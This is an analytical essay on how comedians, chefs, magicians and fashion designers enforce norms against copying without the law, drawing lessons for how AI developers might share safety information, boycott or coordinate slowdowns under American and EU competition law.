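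Reilly's study also suggests that comics are most vulnerable to accusations if they are commercially successful but their peers think little of them. Peers will struggle to punish these comics, because their income depends on audiences who mostly don't care about joke theft. If the same is true of frontier AI developers, rivals may criticize the company with the most popular model more than any other, even though it is the company their criticism harms least.

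### Where the norm came from

Comics did not always object to joke theft. In vaudeville, the variety theatre popular in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, they took one another's material freely. George Burns recalled a theatre manager in North Dakota who posted a list of about 100 jokes that comics could not use because the audience had already heard them. The comics copied down the list and used the jokes at their next booking.

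Between the 1930s and the 1960s, comics mostly told strings of short, interchangeable jokes and competed on delivery. Phyllis Diller could get through twelve punchlines a minute and kept a file of more than 50,000 jokes, about half from her writers. Milton Berle reportedly sat in the front row at other comics' shows with a pen and paper. Oliar recounts in WNYC Studios' *Take My Joke, Please* that Berle would then open his own act by saying he had laughed so hard at the last comic that he almost dropped his pad and pencil.

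This began to change in the late 1950s, when Mort Sahl and Lenny Bruce turned to longer, more personal material. A norm against stealing jokes developed over the same period. Oliar and Sprigman explain it with the economist Harold Demsetz's theory that people create property rights once the benefits outweigh the costs. When comics travelled by train, a comic whose joke was stolen in the east could still tell it in the west, but a thief who told it on television could spoil it for the whole country. Theft also became easier to detect, because the comedy clubs that spread in the 1970s and 1980s put several comics on one bill. Personal stories are also easier to recognise than mother-in-law jokes, and harder for another comic to use.

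Oliar and Sprigman date the norm's emergence to the early 1960s, so the clubs came too late to explain why it began, but they may well explain why it grew stronger. Oliar and Sprigman think the norm and the new style of comedy encouraged each other, as original material made theft more obvious and protection made originality more worthwhile.

Strandburg (2009), in *Who's in the Club?*, questioned this explanation. Every comic can steal as well as be stolen from, so it is unclear why comics as a group would prefer a rule against stealing. She suggested that the norm keeps some people out of the trade and leaves more for those in it. It also discourages stale jokes, which helps comedy compete with other entertainment.

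Oliar and Sprigman (2009), in *From Corn to Norms*, answered that comics benefit from the norm because it gives them time to finish their jokes. A comic has to try out a joke in front of audiences night after night before it is any good. If anyone could take it, the comic would rush it onto television half-finished. Demsetz had made the same argument about beavers, which hunters let grow to full size only if nobody else can trap them first. On whether the norm keeps people out, Oliar and Sprigman replied that it makes entry harder for good performers who can't write but easier for good writers who can't perform. This is a good explanation of why comics would want the norm, but it doesn't settle whether the norm reduces the number of comics, because the paper gives no figures for the size of the trade before and after.

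Madison (2009), in *Of Coase and Comics, or, The Comedy of Copyright*, pointed to the market for record albums, which copyright does protect. In the 1960s, long-playing records gave comics room for longer routines and a way to earn money from them. Oliar and Sprigman replied that comics had kept copying one another during more than fifty years of comedy record sales, and that a longer record could just as easily have held more one-liners. Only well-known comics could get a properly promoted album. These points count against records as the whole explanation, but records may still have helped.

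Tushnet suspects that cultural change mattered more than the norm. Oliar and Sprigman accept that the individualism of the 1960s and the end of censorship played a part. They also consider whether comics who could write their own jokes promoted the norm for their own benefit, but doubt it because neither Sahl nor Bruce ever organised other comedians. On any of these accounts, the norm developed over decades without a founding agreement.

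### Should courts help?

In *Custom, Comedy, and the Value of Dissent*, Rothman (2009) argues that courts and legislatures should not defer to the comics' norms, and suggests ways to disrupt them. Smith is more open to legal help, though not through copyright. He suggests considering misappropriation law, under which a business can sometimes sue a competitor for taking what it worked to produce. In 1918 the US Supreme Court applied this law to a news agency that reused a rival's stories. A version for comedy would bind only other comics, and judges could base much of it on the existing norm. Smith admits that judges might extend it too far, and leaves open whether it would be an improvement.

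Oliar and Sprigman doubt that a court could adopt the norm without changing it, just as anniversary presents would mean something different if spouses could sue for them. A judge also can't order comics to bad-mouth a thief or refuse to associate with him, and comics might stop doing either if they thought the law was dealing with thieves. If Oliar and Sprigman had to choose, they would prefer copyright to misappropriation law, because copyright at least expires and allows fair use.

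Their fear that law would crowd out peer pressure is speculative in comedy, since nobody has tested it there. Their original article does cite an experiment in which buyers and sellers treated each other less well after legal sanctions were introduced. The same could happen to AI safety norms as governments turn them into law, although AI developers have much less peer enforcement to lose.

### Joke theft on social media

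When Oliar and Sprigman wrote, they saw no reason to suspect that the norms were working badly. Pham's *Standing Up for Stand-Up* revisits that judgement now that social media is widespread. The norms still deter insiders, because bookers, managers and other comics control their access to work. But someone who reposts jokes to a large online following doesn't need these people for work, so they can't punish him by denying him club spots.

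In 2019 comedians urged people to unfollow FuckJerry, an Instagram account that had built a huge audience partly by reposting other people's jokes. In the subtitle of *Intellectual Property In Stand-Up Comedy*, Pham (2020) writes that the campaign's hashtag "is not enough". Pham says courts and scholars have seldom examined joke theft on social media, and looks for remedies outside court, in both online and physical institutions.

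Comics may also have become more interested in the law. In 2008 they described lawsuits as "just not the way it's done", but *Copyright Is a Joke* (2024) reports that they would like to use the law against joke theft. It also finds that no existing legal mechanism suits material that changes with every performance. It proposes keeping the norms and supplementing them with parts of the legal system, because comics enforce the norms too inconsistently on their own.

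## Cuisine and magic: withholding secrets from those who misuse them

Comedians punish a joke thief by damaging his reputation and refusing to perform on the same bill. Chefs and magicians can also stop sharing secrets with a thief. People in both trades learn partly from secrets colleagues share with them, so someone who misuses one may not be told others.

This kind of refusal to deal seems to require little sacrifice from the punisher. A comic who won't share a bill may lose a night's pay, but a chef who keeps a recipe from a known copier is also protecting the recipe. That selfish reason to punish should reduce second-order free riding. But nobody can take back a secret once the thief knows it, so the threat only works on people who want to learn more.

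### The chefs' three rules

New recipes are worth a lot to a top restaurant. The Michelin Guide, which awards restaurants up to three stars, looks for original dishes, and losing a star can cut a restaurant's sales by as much as half. But the law does little to protect recipes. Copyright covers the text and photographs in a cookbook but not the ingredients or the method, and few dishes are novel enough for a patent. Trade secret law could in principle cover a technique that diners can't see, but chefs rarely bring such cases.

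Fauchart and von Hippel (2008), in *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems*, studied how accomplished French chefs protect their intellectual property without the law. They interviewed ten chefs with restaurants near Paris, seven of whom had Michelin stars. They then posted questionnaires to 485 chefs recognised by the Michelin guide and got 104 back, ten of which were practically blank. Of the remaining 94, 62% came from chefs with one star, 7% from chefs with two, and the rest from chefs with a lesser form of recognition. None came from a chef with three stars, so the survey provides little evidence about the most famous chefs, who probably have the least to fear from their peers.

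The same three norms came up in every interview. A chef must not copy a colleague's recipe exactly, although he may create a variation on it. He must not pass on what a colleague told him in confidence without that colleague's permission. And he must credit whoever created a recipe. Chefs don't write these rules down, and they can't specify how different a variation has to be, but they think they can recognize a copy.

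Chefs who break the rules become the subject of gossip, lose their colleagues' respect and get fewer answers when they ask for help. One interviewee said that if another chef copies a recipe exactly, "we won't communicate information to him in the future." Another gave the researchers a letter from a famous chef to a former employee, who had presented the chef's recipes on television without naming him. The chef accused the former employee of "a rare ingratitude" and sent copies of the letter to colleagues.

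Fauchart and von Hippel give an example of how much faster a community can act than a court. In March 2006 an Australian chef working in New York noticed that the website of Interlude, a restaurant in Melbourne, showed dishes that looked identical to those of leading American restaurants. He posted links to photographs of both on eGullet, an online forum for chefs and food enthusiasts. Interlude's chef, Robin Wickens, had interned at one of the American restaurants, Alinea in Chicago. He took down his photographs and replied that people were bound to imitate and develop new techniques. Most people who responded condemned him, and newspapers picked up the story. The forum closed the discussion after five days, and Wickens wrote to two of the American chefs to apologise for not crediting them. Fauchart and von Hippel don't report whether he lost any customers or whether other chefs stopped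 sharing with him.

### Whom chefs refuse to tell

Interviewees may exaggerate how strictly their trade punishes people, so the questionnaire asked about specific decisions. About 90% of respondents had received at least one request for recipe information from a colleague in the past year, and 28% had received six or more. Roughly a third said another chef would find it hard to reproduce at least half of their recipes without their help, so they had something worth withholding.

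Each chef described the last request he had granted and the last he had refused. For each, he said whether he had expected the person asking to copy the recipe exactly, get permission before passing the information on, and credit him. The researchers scattered these questions among others and did not tell the chefs that they were studying norms.

The chefs were more likely to share with people they expected to follow the norms. If expectations made no difference, a gap as large as the one observed for exact copying would arise by chance less than 0.35% of the time (61 chefs). The figure was 1.4% for credit (72 chefs) and 6.3% for passing information on (65 chefs). Fauchart and von Hippel call all three results significant, but the last misses the usual 5% cut-off. They also tested for a difference in only one direction, and a two-sided test would roughly double these figures. The evidence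 is good for copying, reasonable for credit and weak for passing information on. The study doesn't report how much more often chefs shared with people they trusted.

The answers have other possible explanations. A chef who had refused someone might have decided afterwards that the person was untrustworthy, or he might have refused only to protect his recipe, not to punish anyone. Fauchart and von Hippel reply that self-protection enforces the norm anyway, because a chef with a reputation for copying gets less information whatever his colleagues' motives are. This is true as long as his reputation is accurate. The researchers asked what chefs expected of their colleagues but had no data on how those colleagues behaved, so some of the people refused may have done nothing wrong.

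Refusing also has a drawback. Of 68 chefs who described a refusal, 23 expected the other person to be less willing to help them in future, and only two expected more help. Of 68 who described sharing, 22 expected more help and four expected less. Chefs are in effect trading information, so each refusal may lose them a trading partner.

### Why some copiers get away with it

A larger study in Italy found similar rules. Andrew King, Giada Di Stefano and Gianmario Verona first consulted eight Michelin chefs in Milan, who described almost the same three norms as the French chefs had. They then sent a survey using invented scenarios to the head chefs of 2,529 restaurants and received 492 complete replies, according to Tuck's *How Italian Chefs Share Knowledge*. Respondents were more willing to share with chefs with strong reputations, who have less need to steal and more to offer in return, and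 with chefs whose behaviour they could easily observe. They were less willing to share with competitors. The resulting paper, *Kitchen confidential?* (2013), concludes that norms matter but don't fully replace other ways of protecting knowledge.

The same three researchers then studied when chefs punish, using 23 interviews and 534 completed surveys. Todesco summarises their results in *Crime and Punishment in Gourmet Cuisine Kitchens*. Besides gossiping and withholding knowledge, Italian chefs may stop lending a violator ingredients or staff. They were 17.2% less inclined to punish a violator with a good reputation, and 18.4% more inclined to punish one whose restaurant was nearby, perhaps because a neighbour's copying does more damage.

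A good reputation therefore brings a chef more secrets and also softens the punishment for misusing them. Comedy has a similar problem, since stars are the hardest joke thieves to punish. However, the chefs were answering questions about hypothetical cases, and they may behave differently when the copied dish is their own. In the interviews, some chefs reacted with anger rather than calculation, especially about the copying of signature dishes.

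The interviewees mostly worried that other chefs would treat the punishment as an offence in itself, although in theory a community should support people who enforce its rules. Withholding information as punishment therefore carries a social risk, which some chefs avoid by not sharing in the first place. Willingness to share was 18.2% lower where the inclination to punish was above the median. A trade can therefore have few violations partly because its members no longer share much with one another.

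### How magicians ration their secrets

Magicians have even more reason to share selectively, because a trick loses much of its value if the audience knows how it works. Jacob Loshin's *Secrets Revealed*, a 2007 draft later published in a book on law and magic, describes their system for doing so.

Intellectual property law protects magic tricks poorly. An inventor has to explain a trick publicly to patent it, and copyright doesn't cover the method. Trade secret law allows a rival to work out the method by watching the show repeatedly, and it may stop protecting a secret that has circulated among magicians. Loshin points out that courts think of a secret as belonging to a person or a firm, whereas magicians want to share it within the trade and keep it from everyone else.

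Magicians deal with this by sorting their secrets into three tiers, which *The Effects of Exposure on the Ecology of the Magic Industry* (Sherlock, 2015) describes in its summary of Loshin. "Popular magic" includes children's sets and cheap tricks that anyone can buy in a shop. "Common magic" circulates in specialist books, journals and club meetings. "Proprietary magic" is the newest and most deceptive material, which leading magicians share selectively and others may often perform only with the inventor's permission. Loshin argues, in a passage quoted in *Intellectual Property Among Magicians* (Salmon, 2007), that the cheap tricks are a kind of misdirection because they satisfy curious members of the public without revealing anything valuable.

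The norms fit these tiers. The norm on exposure forbids magicians from revealing a secret to anyone who isn't a magician. Under the norms on originality and use, a trick's inventor gets credit for it and limited control over who performs it, according to The Laboratorium's *IP Policy Is Tricky* (2007). Magicians share many basic techniques, such as levitations and disappearances, but they expect one another to add something of their own. In *On Magic Ethics* (International Brotherhood of Magicians, 2025), Zabrecky objects to performers who copy another magician's version of a published trick from his performance instead of going back to the original.

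According to Princeton CITP's *Intellectual Property and Magicians*, newcomers get access gradually and must show skill and follow the norms over time before the trade accepts them. Sherlock, a magician himself, gives an example from his own career. As a teenager, he phoned and emailed questions to Jim Steinmeyer, a leading designer of stage illusions. In 2011 he flew to Los Angeles to ask about performing one of Steinmeyer's illusions, and in 2012 Steinmeyer invited him to commission a new one. Sherlock paid Steinmeyer a royalty for the performing rights and had a builder Steinmeyer chose make the apparatus. A designer who picks his customers this carefully can easily turn away someone known for copying.

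Fellow magicians can warn each other about a thief and stop confiding in him or buying from him. Clubs can expel him, and some have ethics committees for unclear cases. Cabinet (2007) recounts that in 1936 The Magic Circle, a society in London, asked David Devant to resign because of an article he had written. Devant was one of Britain's most famous magicians and had been the society's first president, but his standing didn't protect him. He was also in his late sixties, however, and like a comic about to retire, he may have had less to lose.

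The rule against exposing tricks is less clear than it sounds. The American duo Penn and Teller have performed the cups and balls, one of the oldest tricks in magic, with transparent cups, and they remain in good standing with other magicians. Loshin could answer that this trick is only popular magic. The Laboratorium replies that one could explain away almost any awkward case by moving the trick to another tier. If so, magicians have some room to excuse the people they like.

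### The dealer who needed magicians

Walter Blaney, an American magician, discovered that a British company called Illusions Plus was selling copies of one of his illusions. When he complained, the owner told him that no court in the world could stop him. Blaney said he had no intention of going to court, and instead told his many friends in The Magic Circle. Blaney says the company was in bankruptcy court before long.

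This is Blaney's own account, which Loshin quotes and Salmon reprints. Blaney had good reason to enjoy telling it, and it doesn't establish that his complaints caused the bankruptcy, since small companies fail for many reasons. But the story is plausible because a dealer in stage illusions sells mainly to magicians. Blaney's friends and their friends were the company's market, so they could hurt it without persuading the public.

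The same pressure has less effect on sellers further away. The World (2013) reported on a magician whose tricks were being copied and sold on Chinese websites for about a third of his price. The sellers used his name, photographs, videos and advertising text, so a buyer might not have known that the product was a copy. Talking to friends at a London club was unlikely to affect these sellers.

Some magicians also buy copies knowingly. David Ben, a lawyer, magician and historian of magic, complained to Sherlock about performers who buy cheap imitations of an illusion when they could pay its originator. "If we won't pay for it, why should the public?" he asked. These purchases help dealers survive other magicians' disapproval. A boycott like the one Blaney describes works only if customers care more about who invented an illusion than about its price.

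### The Masked Magician

In November 1997 the American television network Fox broadcast a special in which Val Valentino, performing as the Masked Magician, revealed how famous illusions worked. It drew 24.2 million viewers, more than any previous Fox special, and became a series.

Princeton CITP gives a tell-all television special as an example of what gets a magician thrown out of the trade. But that threat did not stop Valentino from making one. He could reveal the secrets he already knew without learning more, and a television network was paying him. His mask also made it harder for other magicians to know whom to punish. The network needed nothing from magicians once it had found one willing to talk, and its viewers had no duty to keep anyone's secrets. Expelling Valentino from a club could not undo the disclosure, because 24 million people had already seen it.

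R.J. Reynolds had done much the same in 1933, when it ran advertisements for Camel cigarettes that explained how illusions worked, including the one in which a woman is sawn in half. The advertisements appeared in more than 1,200 American newspapers over eight months. Loshin recognises this weakness and writes that the threat of exposure comes mainly from competitors outside the industry.

Magicians disagree about how much exposure hurts them. Harry Kellar, a star of the late nineteenth century, took an axe to an expensive trick box after a spectator indicated he knew how it worked. Teller, the silent half of Penn and Teller, told Sherlock that he didn't think learning a secret would "put anyone out of work". Others see exposure as a minor nuisance that pushes inventors to come up with new tricks. Princeton CITP notes that the patent for sawing a person in half has been public since 1923.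 The trick is still a staple, and most people never look up how it works.

This makes the Masked Magician a better example of failed punishment than of a ruined trade. Magic survived, but Sherlock gives no figures for lost bookings or retired illusions, so we can't tell from his study how much the programmes harmed the magicians whose tricks they revealed.

Loshin concludes that magicians' norms work effectively without law, but Sherlock finds that neither the law nor the trade's own institutions give magicians much protection. The prominent magicians he interviewed complained more about one another than about television. Teller said the amount of imitation disgusted him, and Steinmeyer said that the world of magic doesn't teach people to value creativity. Sherlock spoke to only a few people, all with strong views, and neither he nor Loshin measured how often magicians steal. Still, the complaints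 suggest that the norms don't reliably prevent copying.

### Magicians in court

Magicians sometimes turn to the law when their peers can't help. Horace Goldin, who had patented the sawing illusion, sued R.J. Reynolds for unfair competition. The court dismissed the case in 1938, partly because Goldin's patent had already made the trick public. Spanish magicians were later reportedly seeking legal advice about the Masked Magician, according to IP Whiteboard's *Hey Presto! Can magicians conjure up IP protection?* (2009).

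Teller had more success. In his illusion *Shadows*, which he has performed since the 1970s, he cuts the shadow of a rose with a knife and the petals fall from the real flower. In 2012 a friend sent him a YouTube video of a similar act by Gerard Dogge, a European magician who performed as Gerard Bakardy. Armstrong's *Teller & The Shadow Thief* recounts that Dogge was offering to sell the secret for $3,050. Teller offered to pay him to stop. When Dogge refused, Teller sued him in Nevada for copyright infringement and unfair competition.

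Dogge argued that his method was different and that he used a glass bottle instead of a vase. He also claimed that Penn had invited the public to copy the act by saying on stage that nobody would ever figure it out. The judge rejected these arguments in 2014. One Ahead explains that a different hidden method doesn't change what the audience sees. The court held that *Shadows* was a dramatic work and that Dogge had infringed Teller's copyright, but it did not yet decide whether the infringement was wilful.

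Sherlock takes the case as a sign that magicians should use the law to protect their performances rather than their secrets. The judgment wouldn't help against another Masked Magician, because copyright still doesn't cover the method behind a trick. But it gave Teller legal recourse against someone who had already turned down his money and showed no sign of wanting his goodwill.

Loshin writes that magicians might do better to invest in their own institutions than in lawyers, and warns that efforts to strengthen legal protection would discourage them from sharing ideas. Steinmeyer hoped that clubs would teach members to respect original work. Both suggestions might make insiders behave better, but neither would have much effect on a television network.

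### What the violator still needs

The deterrence formula shows roughly how quickly this sanction can lose its force. Suppose a chef gets ten useful answers a year from colleagues, each worth €400 to him, and would lose them all if his colleagues punished him for copying a dish. His yearly loss, L, would be €4,000. If p, q and d are the same as for the patient dog walker (0.8, 0.9 and 0.9), his expected loss is about €26,000, so he won't copy a dish that would earn him €10,000 once.

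If he can learn three-quarters of the same things from cookbooks, the internet or cooks he hires from other kitchens, L falls to €1,000 and the expected loss to about €6,500, so he copies the dish. He does so because he needs his colleagues less, even though they are as observant and as willing to punish him as before.

Exclusion therefore works best in a trade that keeps producing new secrets members can't easily get elsewhere, and the same would apply to AI developers that share safety information. It works badly if a member can make a living from a single secret. In the late 1870s the French magician Buatier de Kolta was performing in Paris with a paper cone that overflowed with tissue flowers. One night a draught blew a few of them off the stage, and a magician in the audience picked one up and hurried out of the theatre. How the flowers were made was an important part of the trick's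 secret. Magic shops sold de Kolta's flowers for a few dollars for the next hundred years.

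## Fashion: tolerated copying and an illegal boycott

Chefs and magicians agree that stealing a colleague's work is wrong, but American fashion designers have never settled the question. Many copy one another openly, some call it "homage", and hardly anyone loses work over it. In the 1930s, though, a group of dress manufacturers organised to punish copying, and their system was more thorough than anything comedians or chefs have had, until the Supreme Court ended it in 1941.

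Like fashion companies, AI developers may not want to punish a breach that they also profit from, and if they punish it together, they may be breaking the law.

### Why designers might not mind

American law leaves most clothing designs unprotected. Copyright covers a designer's sketch of a dress but usually not the dress itself, because a dress is useful and its look is hard to separate from its function. A design patent requires a truly new design and takes more than eighteen months on average to get, by which time the style has probably passed. Trademark law prohibits selling fake handbags with the Louis Vuitton logo, but a chain store can legally copy the cut of a Prada dress and sell it under its own label.

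In *The Piracy Paradox*, Raustiala and Sprigman argue that this freedom to copy helps the industry in two ways, one of which they call "induced obsolescence". People buy fashionable clothes partly to stand out, so a design loses its appeal to the first buyers once everyone has it. Copying speeds this up, so designers can sell those buyers something new sooner. This matters because clothes, unlike computers, don't really improve from year to year, so buyers have less reason to replace them.

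The other is "anchoring". A trend exists only if many clothes look alike, and copying makes them look alike. Shoppers can then see what is in style and are less likely to buy the wrong thing, so they buy more.

An invented example shows when obsolescence is profitable. Suppose a designer earns $100,000 from a dress that stays in style for two years because nobody copies it. With copying, the dress lasts six months and earns her only $40,000, but she can sell four designs in the same two years and earn $160,000. She is better off as long as each design costs her less than $20,000 to create. This assumes that her customers buy their next dress from her.

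Raustiala and Sprigman also think a designer is more likely, over time, to copy than to be copied. If so, a rule against copying would hurt most designers more than it helped them. Peer enforcement then fails at the third condition, because few people have enough of a grievance to punish anyone.

AI developers might have a similar reason to keep quiet when a rival releases a model after less testing. The release gives them an excuse to test less themselves, and some may prefer having that excuse to starting a quarrel.

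### Who loses

In *Of Pirates and Puffy Shirts*, Picker (2007) doubts that designers take turns copying one another. He suspects that most copying is of high-end designers by cheaper brands, and that Dior, which Target may copy, never expects to copy Target in return. If so, the top designers are nearly always the victims. The law may leave them unprotected simply because Wal-Mart has more political influence than the whole high end of the industry.

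Picker also points out that obsolescence helps designers only up to a certain speed. Rich customers pay to own a dress while few other people have it. The shorter that period, the less a designer can charge, and if copies appeared instantly, she could sell these customers nothing.

Smaller designers complain mainly about how fast copies appear. Lazaro Hernandez, a co-founder of the label Proenza Schouler, told Congress in 2011 that photographs from a runway show reach the internet within minutes. Factories can offer copies within days, months before the originals reach shops. In the example above, if early copies cut the designer's earnings to $20,000 a design, four designs bring in $80,000, and she is worse off however low her costs are. Several legal scholars have made related objections. Silvia Beltrametti argued that copying is a major barrier to young designers trying to establish an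 identity. Arielle Cohen argued that it does most harm to mid-level and independent designers, and that the theory does not distinguish close copies from loose interpretations.

Raustiala and Sprigman (2021), in *Faster Fashion*, replied that the camera and the fax machine had made copying fast decades earlier, and that the industry has survived more than 25 years online. They concede that legal protection might sometimes benefit some designers, but they think copyright would do small firms more harm than good, because a big brand can afford a lawsuit that would ruin a newcomer. They also describe a divided industry. The Council of Fashion Designers of America, in New York, has backed several bills to protect designs, while the California Fashion Association has not. Some prize-winning designers told Raustiala and Sprigman that they saw little point in such laws. Every attempt in Congress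 to pass one since 1941 has failed.

The industry's growth is good evidence that it can withstand copying, but weaker evidence that copying helps, since there is no American fashion industry without copying to compare it with. Europe isn't much of a comparison either, because its law protects designs, yet it has the same fashion cycle, plenty of copying and some of the largest fast-fashion companies. Raustiala and Sprigman conclude that the fashion cycle doesn't depend on the law, but in that case the American freedom to copy may not be helping much. A growing industry can still be bad for small designers, and in an earlier article Raustiala and Sprigman accepted that copying may weaken individual designers even as it strengthens the industry.

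Fast fashion also harms people outside the trade. Fashion Nova, an American retailer, introduces 600 to 900 new items a week, and critics blame companies like it for pollution and sweatshop labour. Raustiala and Sprigman take these criticisms seriously but would leave the problems to environmental and labour law. Designers who gain from a faster fashion cycle have little reason to punish one another for the harm it does to the environment or factory workers.

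### The Guild's red cards

Some dress manufacturers in the 1930s strongly objected to copying. Picker quotes a 1936 *Time* article reporting that a dress shown in the morning at $60 would have a $25 copy before sunset. Businesses specialised in sketching other firms' dresses, and copyists bribed delivery boys to let them see the goods.

In 1932 the manufacturers set up the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, and members registered sketches of their original designs with it. The Guild apparently allowed the copying of dresses from Paris. Retailers signed a "declaration of cooperation" promising to sell only original designs, and the Guild sent secret shoppers to look for copies. If a retailer did not comply, the Guild issued a red card and its members stopped supplying that shop. The Guild fined members who supplied it anyway.

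The registry gave members a record for settling disputes, and the secret shoppers made breaches easier to detect. The fines discouraged second-order free riding, in which a manufacturer leaves a boycott to others to avoid losing a customer.

The Guild also chose its target well. As Merges noted, it mostly policed retailers, not the rival manufacturers who made the copies. Copyists needed nothing from Guild members, but they did need shops to sell their copies, and a department store could hardly do without the Guild's dresses. By 1936, Guild members sold more than 60 percent of women's garments priced above $10.75 (about $145 in 2005 money).

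The boycott seems to have worked. *Time* reported that fewer makers of expensive dresses were going out of business and that more of them were designing their own dresses. Makers of $10.75 dresses had mostly copied more expensive dresses, but shops had begun returning suspected copies to them. Some of these makers decided to create their own designs, registered them and joined the Guild as affiliates.

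Picker takes this as evidence that protection increased original design, the opposite of what the piracy paradox suggests. He rightly warns against relying too heavily on one magazine story. The country was also recovering from the worst of the Depression, so fewer firms might have failed anyway.

### The Supreme Court's answer

The *Time* article was about a lawsuit against the Guild by Filene's, a Boston department store that had received a red card. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law, later brought its own case, which reached the Supreme Court.

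In 1941 the Court held that the Guild's practices were unfair competition and violated the Sherman and Clayton Acts, the main American competition statutes. It rejected the Guild's defence that its methods were "reasonable and necessary" to protect manufacturers, workers, retailers and consumers from copying. A lower court had just ruled against a similar guild of hat makers, although the judges accepted that a hat designer "suffers a real loss" when someone copies a new design. The law let anyone copy hats, and the hat makers could not override it by agreement among themselves.

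Maurice Rentner, the Guild's head, predicted that the ruling would finish the American dress industry. The industry survived, and by 1947 he was asking for a law to protect designs for six months. Leon Bendel Schmulen, of the store Henri Bendel, disagreed, saying that by the time cheaper lines copied one of the store's designs, it was "probably time for it to go."

The rancher Frank Ellis and the Masked Magician could ignore their peers. The Guild had the opposite problem. Shops depended on its members so much that it could do real damage, a position competition lawyers call market power. Comics who jointly refuse to share a bill with a joke thief are also organising a boycott, but one that small is unlikely to prompt a federal investigation. Frontier developers who organised a boycott couldn't count on avoiding an investigation.

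### What one AI company may do alone

The most important American rule for competitors is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts apply it in two main ways. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, meaning that they condemn them without examining their actual effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Both government agencies and private plaintiffs can bring cases.

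The European Union's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It bans agreements and looser "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition, and gives limits on "technical development" as an example. An agreement can be exempt if the companies prove that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves enough competition.

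Both rules require some form of coordination, so a company that acts alone faces little legal risk from them. A developer can criticise a rival's safety record, stop selling to it, or stop sharing research with it. A cloud provider can drop a customer if its contract allows. Several companies may even do the same thing at the same time if each decided independently. The main exception is a dominant company, which both legal systems restrict more tightly because it could shut out competitors by refusing to deal. False accusations can also lead to a defamation suit.

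Felstead likewise sees little risk under section 1 if a developer decides on its own to pause work on a model, even under public pressure.

### Sharing safety information

Developers can probably share a good deal. Felstead thinks most joint safety testing and exchange of incident reports would be legal under the rule of reason. Some of this already happens. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, have agreed to share information.

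A company with access to a rival's unreleased model may also learn the rival's launch date or product plans, and competitors who know these things can more easily stop competing. Felstead also worries that companies will avoid even lawful cooperation because they lack clear guidance on the limits.

EU law is fairly permissive toward joint research. Regulation 2023/1066 exempts some research agreements from Article 101, on the grounds that companies with complementary skills or assets are likely to make more progress together. But for competitors the exemption generally applies only if their combined market share is 25 percent or less, which the leading developers might well exceed. They would then have to justify the agreement on its own merits. The exemption also excludes most agreements to limit output.

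### A joint boycott

Suppose three leading developers agree not to rent computers from any cloud provider that serves a fourth developer, which has skipped its safety tests. This would work like the Guild's red card, with cloud providers in place of department stores, and it would probably be illegal in the United States. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court has been less quick to condemn boycotts *per se*, reserving that treatment mainly for cases in which companies with market power cut a competitor off from suppliers or customers. This agreement closely fits that description. In the EU, it would probably count as a restriction by object, so the authorities would not have to prove its effects.

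The developers would reply that they were protecting the public, not their profits. An engineers' association made a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), defending its ban on competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. EU law leaves a little more room for the argument, but the developers would still have to show that no milder measure would have worked.

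A milder option than a boycott is often available. A standards body could publish a test and report which models pass it, and each customer could decide what to do with the result. One of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggested that a standards body could deal with safety concerns under existing law.

### An agreement to slow down

An agreement to slow down punishes nobody, but it may be riskier than sharing information because it directly limits what companies produce. Felstead analyses a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models until someone has investigated and put safeguards in place.

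The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If they contract with one another, Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat the agreement as a restriction of output and condemn it *per se*. They could instead each sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who would tell all of them to pause when one company's model failed. One company's failure would still suppress another's output, but the companies could at least argue for the rule of reason. Courts have made similar allowances for sports leagues, which can't hold a match unless rival teams agree on the rules. If a law required the pause, there would be no violation.

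A court may soon have to consider some of these issues. On 18 September 2026, days after the heads of several AI companies publicly backed a slowdown, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reported that the plaintiffs do not mind each company slowing down on its own but object to an agreement to do so, which they say would make their subscriptions less valuable.

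The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports and have no leaked emails, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They claim that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the deal in public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law, and OpenAI's Sam Altman answered that his company need not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's answer as proof of intent.

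These are only allegations, and executives who publicly agree have not necessarily made a deal. But the case points to a problem for any norm among a few large competitors, who have to discuss a rule to agree on what it means. A plaintiff may later present that discussion as a conspiracy.

### Proposed exemptions

The narrowest proposed exemptions from competition law cover information sharing. Since 2015, US law has let companies share information about cyber threats without breaching competition law, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff in July 2026 that would let AI developers share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that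 senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in that year's defence legislation.

Felstead would go further and amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This law already requires courts to judge many joint research projects under the rule of reason, and it lets companies that notify the government limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. But it does not cover agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

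AI companies have gone further and approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term implies that the companies want to keep competitors out. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

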